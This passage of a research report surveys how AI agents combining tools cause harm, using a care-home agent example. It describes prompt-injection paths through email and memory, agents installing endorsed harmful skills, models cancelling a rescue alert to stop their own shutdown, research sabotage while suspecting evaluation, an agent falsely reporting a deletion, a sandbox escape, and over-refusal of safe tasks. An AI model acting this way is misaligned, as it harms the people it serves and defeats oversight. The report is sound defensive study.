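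Such restrictions are hard to write in a form that software can check. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and consider this step the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Blocking individual commands may also not be enough. In one study of customer service agents, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated that result.

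## Graph searches of permissions and tool chains

Permissions, like devices, can be harmful in combination, and accountants dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. An employee who can both add suppliers to a company's books and pay their invoices can invent a supplier and pay it. Neither permission is suspicious by itself, since somebody has to do each job. The usual remedy is *separation of duties*, which means giving the two jobs to different people.

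### Conflict tables

*Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, gives this rule and several others, such as that someone who orders goods may not also confirm their delivery. To find violations, the office recommends analysing users' permissions and checking that nobody can override the separation, even under pressure.

Auditors record which pairs of duties one person should not hold in a conflict table, which lists the same duties along the top and down the side and marks each forbidden pair. The *Segregation of Duties Matrix* (2021) from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts in the US covers 30 duties, or 435 pairs. *Segregation of Duties*, a tip sheet from the Research Foundation for SUNY, New York's state university, adds a check for cases where one person does hold both duties. If someone can add suppliers and approve invoices, a colleague who can't add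 suppliers should review the list of new ones. Software can apply such a table automatically. Microsoft's *Set up and apply segregation of duties* describes a business system that logs a conflict whenever a user's roles break a rule.

In Georgia's table, the duty "Add/Edit Access within the System" conflicts with nearly every other duty, because anyone who can change access can give themselves whatever permission they lack. One of the care home agent's five tools gives it this power. But a conflict table covers only pairs of duties that one person holds, so it doesn't show how an outsider might reach a medical file in four steps, using permissions that belong to different people and programs.

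### Searching for a path

A graph can show which resources an account can reach or influence. Its *nodes* are accounts, groups, programs and resources, and an *edge* from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can reach or influence the second. The search starts at one account, finds every node one edge away, then repeats from those nodes until it finds nothing new. If it reaches a protected resource, the path to that resource is a finding. The search needs to follow each edge at most once, so it is fast even with thousands of edges, and it doesn't have to check every subset of tools.

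*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces the idea to earlier security research. In the 1970s, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied whether someone could acquire a right through a series of permitted changes, and showed that this is hard to decide unless the system restricts the possible changes. Security researchers later drew *attack graphs* of how an intruder could move through a network, where each edge has explicit preconditions.

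Suppose the care home gets some of its night workers from an agency. A booking clerk at the agency enters these workers' names in the home's rota and emails the AI agent about late changes. The agent adds everyone on tonight's rota to a group called the night team, whose members can read residents' medical files. The clerk has no reason to see those files.

| Edge | Why the home allows it | Cost of removing it |
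|---|---|---|
| Clerk to rota | The agency knows who is coming | The manager has to type in every name |
| Clerk to mailbox | The agency reports sickness and delays | The home hears about problems too late |
| Rota to agent | The agent needs to know who is on shift | The agent can't plan around the staff |
| Mailbox to agent | The agent handles routine email | Someone has to read the agency's messages |
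| Agent to night team | New workers have access when they arrive | A care worker has to add each newcomer |
| Night team to medical files | Workers need to know about allergies and medicines | Residents get unsafe care |

The search starts from the clerk and reaches the rota and the mailbox, then the agent, then the night team and finally the medical files. The clerk could get to the files in two ways, by putting his own name on the rota or by trying prompt injection by email. Nobody decided to give him access to the files, and there is a good reason for each permission along the way.

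Both paths from the clerk to the medical files use the edge from the agent to the night team, which is easy to remove. Removing the clerk's access to the rota instead would leave the path through the mailbox open. The agent therefore must not add anyone to a group that can read medical files. A care worker on shift adds new members after checking their identity. When the search runs again from the clerk, it reaches the agent but not the files.

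This graph mixes edges that show authority with edges that show information flow. The clerk has authority to edit the rota, but he has none over the agent and can only supply text that it may read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, recommends drawing one graph for delegated authority and another for where information came from and where it can go. A tool belongs in both, because the agent needs authority to call it and may then read untrusted text in the result. An evaluator who drew only the authority graph would miss the path through the mailbox.

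The graph also needs a separate node for an agent's memory, because information can be stored there before it does any harm. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates this with an instruction planted in a report on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The instruction came back to the agent later through its saved conversation history. The agent was allowed to read the history and to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it was not thereby allowed to send the history to whomever the planted text named.

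Several groups now build such graphs automatically. *AgentFlow* (2026) derives one from an agent's code, then checks whether text from a prompt can reach the inputs of a sensitive tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) builds its graph from transfers between users, agents, tools and databases while the system runs. It resets the graph after each round, so it is probably better at catching paths within one task than paths that pass through a note the agent saved during an earlier task.

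Parisel's own proposal, meant for organisations with many agents, uses a graph in which two agents are connected if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. An agent's reach then includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence. The search looks for patterns such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests. If the care home had a second agent approve changes to access, and that agent relied on the first agent's notes, the approval would provide little protection.

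The method is deliberately cautious, and an edge does not prove that a harmful sequence would occur. To keep the graph readable, Parisel drops any edge whose score falls below a threshold. The score depends on how far apart the agents' permissions are in the organisation and how sensitive the resources are. In his worked example, a real link from an approving agent back to the requesting agent scores 0.014, below the threshold of 0.219, so he omits it. Since an omitted link could be one step in a longer path, an evaluator should probably run the search without the threshold at least once.

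### The lethal trifecta and toxic flows

Some dangerous combinations have a recognisable form. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He argues that language models follow instructions from any source and can't reliably tell the owner's from a stranger's. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to get the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

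Vendors have usually fixed these leaks in their own products by blocking the way data gets out. Those fixes don't protect someone who connects tools from several suppliers, which MCP encourages. Willison is also sceptical of filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, since attackers can keep trying, and he advises avoiding the combination altogether.

A table of conflicting pairs could not record the trifecta, because the attack needs all three ingredients. Breaking the trifecta protects against theft, but an agent can also leak data with no attacker involved, as the calendar agent did with its user's medical appointment. The home therefore needs separate rules for accidental leaks.

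A month after Willison's post, Invariant Labs released a preview of *toxic flow analysis*, which turns much the same idea into a search. The program builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls. It labels each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then looks for sequences that would break security and scores them. The analysis can use both the list of installed tools and records of what an agent does while running.

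Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow. A *data leak* flow combines a tool that reads untrusted content, a tool that exposes private data and a tool that can send data to an attacker. A *destructive* flow needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money. One tool can fill several roles. For example, an email tool can fill all three in a data leak flow because it reads messages from strangers, exposes private messages and sends new ones.

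The scanner now belongs to Invariant Labs' parent, the security company Snyk. It connects to each installed MCP server, retrieves the tools' descriptions and sends them to Snyk for analysis. That makes it easy to run, but a tool described as "read a file" looks the same whether the folder holds lunch menus or medical files. Invariant Labs gave no error rates when it announced the method. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the technology consultancy Thoughtworks considers the method promising but still in its early stages.

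### How many tools could join a harmful chain

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, counted how many publicly available tools could contribute to a data leak. They collected MCP servers from two hosting sites and one open-source list, keeping only those that install with a single standard command. This gave them 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools.

A language model then read all of each server's tool descriptions and looked for three capabilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. Three reviewers checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. At this stage, 5,666 tools seemed to have at least one of these capabilities. Zhao and colleagues next ran the tools in a real host application, using traceable fake secrets where possible, and the reviewers checked the logs.

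Only 1,062 tools, or 8.7%, passed this second stage, which shows how exaggerated a tool's description can be. These tools came from 370 servers, so 27.2% of the servers could contribute to a harmful chain. The true share may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that Zhao and colleagues could not easily get, and some others would not run. They report that the language model found 98% of the risky tools in the first stage. But the reviewers who set the standard for that figure saw the model's summary and reasoning, so they may have overlooked some of the same tools the model missed.

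A tool also counts as able to contribute if it merely reads web pages, and most such tools are useful and harmless. The distribution of capabilities is more informative. In total, 128 servers could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out, but only two could do all three. Checking one server at a time would therefore find almost nothing, even though there are about 1.9 million ways to choose one server for each role.

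Zhao and colleagues tested whether such chains work by building ten from popular tools and planting instructions in content that the agent would read. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined tools with little in common, for web pages, work plans and a music collection. In a separate test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attack, while most attacks on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. All these models are from 2025. The host was set to run every call without asking for approval. A path in a graph therefore shows that a leak is possible, but how likely it is depends heavily on the model and on whether anyone approves the calls.

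### Searching backwards from a harm

Most pairs of tools are unrelated, and a good graph leaves them unconnected. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model list what each of 914 simulated tools needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it might do. They drew an edge wherever one tool's effect could supply something another tool needs. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share one. This produced 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of the 834,482 possible.

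The search starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and follows random edges backwards for up to 12 steps. The language model then turns the path into a realistic situation with a harmless request from the user, and a simulated agent tries to carry out the request. If the attempt causes harm, the program swaps some of the tools for neighbours in the graph. If the agent gets stuck, the program corrects its record of the tool that blocked the agent and rebuilds the earlier steps.

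Jung and colleagues ran 250 situations on each of four agents, and 192 of the 1,000 runs ended in harm. An earlier method, in which a language model proposes the chains itself, produced 105 harmful runs. Agents used 41.5% of the tools on average with the graph and 13.9% with the earlier method, which supports the idea that language models keep returning to familiar combinations when they propose chains without a graph.

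The exact rate is less certain. Two language models judged each case, and it counted as harmful only if both agreed that harm had occurred. Counting cases where either model found harm would have raised the rate by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the agent. Each test ran once, and the model that built the graph also simulated the tools.

### One policy for a whole chain

Finding a harmful path is useful only if something then blocks it. Most agent software checks each tool call separately, so an agent may read an internal document and then upload it because each call is allowed on its own. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the chain as a whole. It cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. That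 share is probably higher than in agents generally, because the study used a program designed to find multi-tool faults.

In this proposal from Microsoft researchers, every tool has a policy with six fields. Before a session starts, software combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested.

| Field | Value for the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Security controls (allow, restrict or deny) | The strictest setting of each control |
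| Sensitivity of the data | The highest level of any tool |
| Ban on sending data outside | In force if any tool has it |
| Direction of data flow | Outward if any tool sends data outside |
| Permitted network zones | Only the zones all the tools share |
| Longest session | The shortest limit of any tool |

The software rejects the chain if these values conflict. For example, no chain may combine confidential data with a tool that sends data outside, and at least one network zone must allow every tool in the chain. Checking tools only in pairs can miss a conflict over zones. If three tools may run in zones A and B, B and C, and A and C respectively, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

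Adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so a reviewer who has approved a chain can focus on what a new tool would add.

A second check runs during the session, because a tool cleared for confidential data may open either a public leaflet or a salary list. The software records the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read so far. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, an agent reads public documents, then looks up salaries and tries to upload its results to the cloud. The software blocks the upload and ends the session.

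Schneider and colleagues tested the first check on a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 different policies. In the default mode, which requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data in the chain, the check rejected 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets less trusted tools handle sensitive data as long as it stays inside the organisation, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures depend on how policies are distributed in the catalogue, and Schneider and colleagues did not measure how much useful work an agent could still do.

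They argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, because someone will complain about a blocked task and fix the policy, but nobody can take back a leak. This is reasonable for leaks but less convincing where the blocked task protects someone. The email policy in their catalogue is incompatible with all 15 others, so an agent under these rules could not look up who is on shift and then email a worker to say her shift has changed.

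### Cold rooms and empty shifts

All these methods, like the Alloy check of the calendar agent, follow data and authority. This works well for leaks and stolen access, but most of the losses that the care home worries about involve neither.

On the night when the agent sends low-temperature alerts to the heating contractor and leaves the radiator off in room 9, the heating tool reads no text from strangers, holds no private data and sends nothing outside. The tool isn't destructive under Invariant Labs' definition either, because anyone can turn a radiator back on, although a resident may not recover from a night without heat. Schneider and colleagues' catalogue has a similar gap, with no field for what a tool might switch on or off. It labels a scheduling tool "internal" and records that its data stays inside the organisation. If the home labelled its heating schedule and its rota this way,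 the check would allow any combination of the two.

The rule that extra tools can only tighten a policy also makes it impossible to allow a heating change only while the low-temperature alarm works.

An evaluator can add physical harm to a graph by hand. Jung and colleagues did so by including it among their ten kinds of harm, though only five of their 914 tools control a smart home. The care home could give the heating tool the effect "bedroom gets cold" and the alert tool the effect "nobody in the building is told". Physical channels, such as the draught from the garden door, need their own edges.

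Even then, an ordinary path search would miss what happened that night in room 9. Jung and colleagues connect two tools when the first makes it possible to run the second. The agent can turn off a radiator wherever the alerts go, so the graph has no edge between the two commands. The graph needs a node for the hazard itself, "cold bedroom and nobody told", which the search counts as reached only when both effects are present. Someone has to write that node, and an STPA or a HAZOP is the natural source. The resulting constraint is that the agent must not turn off the heating in an occupied bedroom while that room's low-temperature alerts go outside the building.

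An unstaffed shift is even harder to represent in a graph. Edges stand for things an agent can do, but a shift can go unstaffed because the agent did nothing. For example, if a worker calls in sick at eight in the evening and the message goes unread, nobody arranges cover. A graph search has no path to find in this case because the agent used no permission.

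## Experiments with AI agents that combine tools

A graph can show that the care home's agent is able to send the alerts elsewhere and then turn off a radiator, but not whether it ever would. To find out, researchers give an agent its tools in a *sandbox*, a copy of the system cut off from the outside world, and record what changes.

### Alone, then together

The basic experiment gives the agent a task under four conditions: with neither of the two tools under study, with only tool A, with only tool B, and with both. If harm appears almost entirely in the last condition, the combination is probably responsible. In the care home, tool A might be a report of which bedrooms are empty and tool B the heating control. A run would count as harmful if an occupied bedroom in the sandbox fell below the temperature in its resident's care plan. The agent's written output doesn't affect the count, because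 an agent can describe a dangerous plan without carrying it out, or let a room get too cold and then report no problems.

The results can show whether the tools make the harm possible, whether the agent notices the harm, and whether the agent causes it unprompted, after an ordinary request that doesn't ask for it or hint at it. If a tester tells the agent to turn off every radiator on a freezing night and it does, the harm is possible, but this is little evidence of whether the agent would cause it unprompted.

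Building a sandbox is slow when somebody has to program every tool. ToolEmu, a method from 2023, instead has a language model imitate the tools. The agent sends a command, and the model writes a plausible reply. Adding a tool takes only a description, but the replies may be inconsistent. For example, one reply might give the temperature of room 9 as 14 degrees, and another two calls later might give it as 20, even though the radiator is off.

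Newer tests mostly use ordinary programs that track the state of a simulated world. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents run smart homes, the software rejects any command a device can't accept, updates the simulated home after each valid command, and checks the home's final state. The largest home has 135 devices. Imitating tools is still useful when there are too many to program, as in Jung and colleagues' search over 914 tools.

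### Three ways for skills to interact

Many agents now load *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for a kind of task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench, a test of what happens when an agent uses several skills together (SCR stands for skill composition risk). The test covers three mechanisms.

In *capability flow*, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, the agent uses the report of empty bedrooms to choose which radiators to turn off. In *trust transfer*, a favourable review from one skill leads the agent to accept something it would otherwise refuse, such as an unfamiliar update for the door locks. In *authorization confusion*, the agent treats advice or background information as permission. A note that a relative's request looks properly documented might lead it to share a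 care plan that nobody has agreed to share.

Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path π through the skills, in circumstances *h*, as

r_π(h) = a_π(h) × q_π(h),

where *a* is the chance that the agent takes the path and *q* is the chance that the path then leads to harm. Suppose the agent uses the report to turn off radiators on 30% of freezing nights, and on 2% of those nights the report lists a room whose resident has just come back from hospital. The risk is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, or six freezing nights in 1,000.

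The formula is useful because the two factors have different remedies. The home could reduce *a* by keeping the report from the agent, though it would then heat many empty rooms. Or it could reduce *q* by having a care worker look into each listed room. If the worker catches nine in ten of the errors, the risk falls to six nights in 10,000. The constraint is that the agent must not turn off a radiator on a freezing night until someone has confirmed that the room is empty.

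With *N* paths of average risk *r*, the chance that at least one leads to harm is roughly 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. For twenty paths with a risk of 0.006 each, the chance is 11%. Xie and colleagues offer this as an approximation and do not claim that real failures are independent. If the paths share a cause, such as the agent's slow clock, harm will occur on fewer nights but through several paths at once.

### What SCR-Bench found

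To study capability flow, Xie and colleagues ran nine models on 150 cases, five times each, with simulated files, services and devices. Each case involved two skills, one that finds targets and one that acts. No run ended in harm when the agent had neither skill or only the one that finds targets. When it had only the skill that acts, 1.4% of runs ended in harm. When it had both, an average of 33.6% did if the request described an ordinary task, and 35.9% if the request told the agent to use the two skills together.

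The large contrast with single skills is largely a result of the scoring. A run counts only if the agent finds a target with one skill and then changes that same target with the other, which an agent with one skill can hardly do. The small difference between the two requests is more informative. It suggests that agents willing to combine the skills this way mostly do so without being told to.

The trust transfer test used a simulated marketplace where agents could install a harmful skill. Across five models, with 401 trials per condition, the agents installed it in 1.1% of trials without an endorsement and in 83.9% after another skill had endorsed it. The authorization test asked ten models whether to approve 118 risky requests in areas such as privacy, finance and staffing. On average, they approved 15.7% when the background information was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was related,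 and 34.0% when a skill added strong advice without giving formal permission.

| Model | Capability flow: both skills, ordinary request | Trust transfer: after endorsement | Risky approvals: unrelated background | Risky approvals: related background | Risky approvals: strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | – | 2.9% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
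| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | – | 26.9% | 40.6% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 47.3% | 81.9% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | – | 10.5% | 8.9% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | – | 20.1% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
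| Average | 33.6% | 83.9% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 34.0% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Two accounted for more than half of the harmful capability flows, and three produced hardly any. A model that resists one mechanism can still be vulnerable to another. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a harmful capability flow after an ordinary request, yet it installed the harmful skill every time another skill endorsed it. An evaluator who tested only one of these mechanisms would have misjudged the care home's agent.

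The rise in risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0% is also not evidence about combining skills, because the related background only described the task and no other skill was involved. For 52 of the cases, Xie and colleagues also tested a skill that reported plain findings without strong advice. The models approved 18.4% of the risky requests with this skill, compared with 35.1% with related background and no skill. So a skill that sticks to facts may do no harm here, and may even make the agent more careful. For the care home, the constraint is that the agent may share a care plan only after a named manager has recorded permission, whatever any other tool reports.

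### Pairs from public marketplaces

SCR-Bench uses constructed cases, so it can't measure how common dangerous pairs are among the skills people really install. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A program recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data out, and checked for ten forbidden combinations. It found none in 651 of the skills when it checked each one alone. Among the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25% had at least one when their capabilities were combined.

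Most of those matches were false alarms. A human reviewer checked 200 of them with help from two language models, and only an estimated 18.2% were real risks. The program looks for words and code patterns, so a skill that merely mentions a capability can trigger a match.

Wang and colleagues then asked three Claude models to carry out one type of harmful task that certain pairs of skills made possible. Haiku 4.5 took at least the first harmful step in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a further check, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the skills. The agents complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when they had no skills, so the pair had little effect on what they did in that test. Because the agents were responding to an explicit request, these results don't show what they would do unprompted.

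Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, come closer to answering that, and they also give a proof of why checking skills one at a time isn't enough. They treat a skill as a set of capabilities. Its capability space, written G(A) for skill A, contains every order in which an agent could use some or all of those capabilities once each. When an agent has both A and B, it can mix their capabilities, and the extra possibilities are

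E = G(A ⊕ B) \ (G(A) ∪ G(B)),

meaning everything the combination allows that neither skill allows alone. If everything in G(A) and G(B) is safe, the combination is unsafe exactly when E contains something unsafe. A scanner that examines A and B separately never looks at E.

E grows quickly. A skill with two capabilities, *a* and *b*, allows four sequences: *a*, *b*, *a* then *b*, and *b* then *a*. Two such skills with no capabilities in common allow 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences together. Eight of those use only one skill, and the other 56 are in E. One unsafe sequence among the 56 is enough to prove that skills that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In the care home, the agent produces such a sequence when it sends the low-temperature alerts to the contractor's mailbox and then turns off the radiator in an occupied bedroom.

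The proof shows where the danger must be but not how often it occurs. Its claim that every part of a safe combination must be safe alone doesn't account for protective tools such as alarms, which can make a risky control safe to use.

Zhou and colleagues started with 4,000 public skills and eight kinds of harm, such as leaking passwords or destroying files. For each kind of harm, they chose 70 pairs of skills that together had the capabilities the harm required, for a total of 560 pairs. Three security scanners had each passed about 98% of these skills. An agent then ran the unmodified pairs in a sandbox, and the researchers counted a run only if the harm occurred there.

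When the request helped the agent connect the two skills, 27.9% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended in harm, as did 9.7% of runs with GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. With a plain request that gave no such help, the rate was 17.0%. This is some of the best evidence that agents can cause this kind of harm unprompted. But the researchers had picked pairs of skills to be dangerous. For random pairs, the rate was 3.1%, which is probably closer to the risk for someone who installs skills without much thought.

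Rates can be much higher when someone is trying to cause harm. In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), attackers who spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests succeeded against the agents of the time in about nine out of ten cases.

### Household alarms with several causes

Those experiments concern software and data, but a mistake about a stove or a water valve can hurt someone directly. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a house with a robot, cameras, networked devices and residents, and gave six models 20 tasks in it. Several tasks begin with the same alarm but differ in what caused it. A smoke alarm could come from oil overheating on the stove, a burning pan, someone frying food or a faulty sensor. The agent can look through a camera or send the robot, but looking takes time, and the pan of overheating oil ignites 170 seconds after the alarm.

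Software checks the house throughout each run. The agent must switch off the stove and call the emergency services if the pan is on fire, but do neither if a resident is cooking. Each model attempted every task twice, and 122 of the 240 runs failed. In 42 of the failed runs the agent took a forbidden action, and in 16 it omitted a required one. The most common problem, in 59 runs, was that an object or part of the house ended up in the wrong state. The best model, Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks each time.

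Astra and two others shut off the stove or the water 40 times after an alarm, 39 of them before looking at an image. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B often failed to act. Across all its tests in that house, it made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off a real leak.

HomeLoop fails an agent both for interrupting a meal and for letting a pan burn, so the 42 forbidden actions don't show that acting is more dangerous than failing to act. Most care homes would accept a cold dinner to prevent a fire. It would be reasonable to let the agent switch off the stove as soon as a smoke alarm sounds, provided the alarm also reaches a care worker who can go and look.

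ElMallah and colleagues also took tools away. Astra had failed a task with a harmless spill by shutting off the water main. It passed without access to the home's devices because it could no longer overreact. But when Astra and Gemma lost the house cameras, both failed a task with a false doorbell alert that they had handled before, although the robot still had its own camera. Removing a tool removes some hazards, but it can also remove the information that prevents others.

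Gemma also did worse in other buildings. In ten other simulated homes, it passed 42.0% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It took forbidden actions in 15 of those runs, after taking none in the main tests. In seven of eight homes, it turned off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it never did in the original house. An agent that passes every test in one care home could therefore still behave badly in another.

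A sandbox can also catch harm from inaction, which a graph search misses. In one HomeLoop task, a resident leaves home without asking for anything and the agent should lock up, but none of the six models did. The care home could test the unread sickness message in the same way, by checking whether two people are on duty when the night shift begins.

### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

An agent may know that something is dangerous in general and still fail to notice the danger during a task. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 164 laboratory tasks, first with multiple-choice questions and then by asking them to identify the hazards and plan what to do. The models scored 32.0% lower on average on the open-ended tasks. Stricter scoring could explain part of this drop, but probably not most of it, because people's scores fell only from 92.0 to 87.3. An evaluator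 will therefore learn very little about how the care home's agent behaves at night by asking it whether a cold bedroom is dangerous.

Household tests show a similar gap. According to ElMallah and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the chores in a test called IS-Bench, but only 33.8% safely. Warning an agent about safety can help, but it can also make the agent refuse safe instructions. In *MADRA*, Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025) gave GPT-4-based planners a mix of unsafe household instructions and similar-sounding safe ones, such as microwaving a metal bowl versus a ceramic one. The ordinary planners rejected under 10% of the unsafe instructions. A prompt telling the model to consider safety raised this to 85%, but the model then refused up to 40% of the safe ones. Such refusals can be dangerous too, for example if an agent in a care home won't turn on the heating because heaters can cause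 fires.

Even when an agent does something harmful, it may be unclear what the agent noticed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of a company founder who was hiding from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The agent read the record of the payment, a lawyer's instruction not to send the figures yet, and a question from a worried investor. It then helped the founder without writing that this might be fraud. In another run, it identified the problem and refused. The model was therefore able to recognise the fraud, but it is unclear whether it did so in the first run.

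Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that fails to recognize a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and proceeds. If the care home's agent locks the garden door because its record wrongly shows everyone indoors, a more accurate headcount will help. If the record correctly shows someone outside and the agent still locks the door because the schedule requires it, the home needs a lock that rejects the command.

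### Cancelling a rescue

The best-known test of an ordinary control that could have fatal consequences comes from a study of agentic misalignment that Anthropic published in June 2025. In the scenario, an agent monitors a company's emergency alerts and, as LawAI describes it, can cancel any that seem unimportant. This is a sensible control because false alarms waste time. An executive who plans to shut the agent down becomes trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert goes to the emergency services, and the agent can cancel it.

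Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs. A cancellation could in principle be a mistake, so scoring a run also requires checking the agent's reasoning.

The scenario shows that the models of the time could recognise a fatal outcome and cause it with an everyday tool. Nobody asked them to, but calling the behaviour unprompted would be misleading, because the designers had given the agent a strong reason to get rid of the executive. Willison calls the scenario "particularly contrived", and few alert systems will put an agent in that position, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often an agent would cancel a real alert.

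Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude took such a prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in a story might, which would partly explain results like these. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, a less dramatic version of the scenario might produce fewer cancellations made for revenge, but models could still cancel to reduce the number of alerts.

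Later work has mostly retested the other scenarios from the 2025 study. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios and found that newer models mostly refused to do harm. It concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues tracked blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They found that training Claude on similar dilemmas reduced its bad behaviour in these tests but not in a broader set of tests. A good score on a well-known scenario may therefore mean only that the model has learned to handle that scenario. These results don't show how the newest models would treat the cancelled alert.

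A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs, and in 12 of the 20 it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the project about as often when it didn't mention this, so the suspicion may not have affected its behavior, but 20 runs are too few to be sure.

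A less dramatic test would suit a care home better. The manager asks for quieter nights, then a simulated resident falls and the alarm goes to the agent, which can cancel it. Half of the runs could leave out the manager's request to show how much difference it makes. The sandbox should record what information the agent had about the fall and whether help arrived.

The number of runs matters as well. If the agent cancels no alarms in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the limit is about 3%, or one alarm in 33. No practical number of runs would bring the limit low enough for an alarm that saves lives, so the home should block the agent from cancelling fall alarms and allow only a care worker who has seen the resident to do so.

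## Red-team audits of tools in working products

Red-team auditors test the product that people use, with its real settings and accounts, rather than a test environment built by researchers. This matters because many dangerous details come from the installation rather than the language model. For example, whether the care home's agent can send fall alerts to a handset that is switched off depends on the alert software and how it was set up.

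### From a list of tools to a retest

The auditors first list every tool the agent can call, with each setting it accepts and the account it uses. They take this from the running system, since a tool's description may not match its code. For example, the care home's alert-routing tool is described as "choose who receives an alert", but it accepts any phone number or email address, has an optional end time, and logs in with the installer's account, which can also mute alerts.

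The auditors then call each tool and check what happens outside the agent, because the agent's own report may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that claimed to have deleted a confidential email but had actually wiped its own email software, leaving the message in the online mailbox. In the care home, the auditors route a test alert to a handset that is switched off. The alert software returns "route updated" even though nothing rings.

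Next they choose the losses, ideally from an existing STPA or HAZOP. The main loss for this tool is that a resident comes to harm because nobody answers an alert. The auditors look for combinations that could lead to it, such as a new alert route followed by a rota change or a radiator turned off.

Testers also decide which people to play. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools the attacker can use, what deception the testers may try, and what counts as success. A relative who can only send emails has far fewer options than a manager who can instruct the agent. The care home test should also include a manager who means no harm and only wants quieter nights.

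The tests need a copy of the alert software, spare handsets and a simulated sensor, because if a test turned off the real alarm, a resident who fell could lie unnoticed. The auditors have to check that the copy is cut off from everything else. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google’s Gemini went rogue and breached three companies* that Gemini escaped its sandbox, guessed passwords and breached the companies.

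In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected agents to Home Assistant, a popular home automation program, with dummy devices and some real ones, such as a light. The agents could use only selected functions, through a temporary login that the user could revoke at any time. The researchers left out all critical devices, so the tests were safe but couldn't show what an agent would do with a boiler. A dummy boiler would help, but it would accept commands without heating any rooms, so it wouldn't reveal that the care home's radiators take four hours to heat them.

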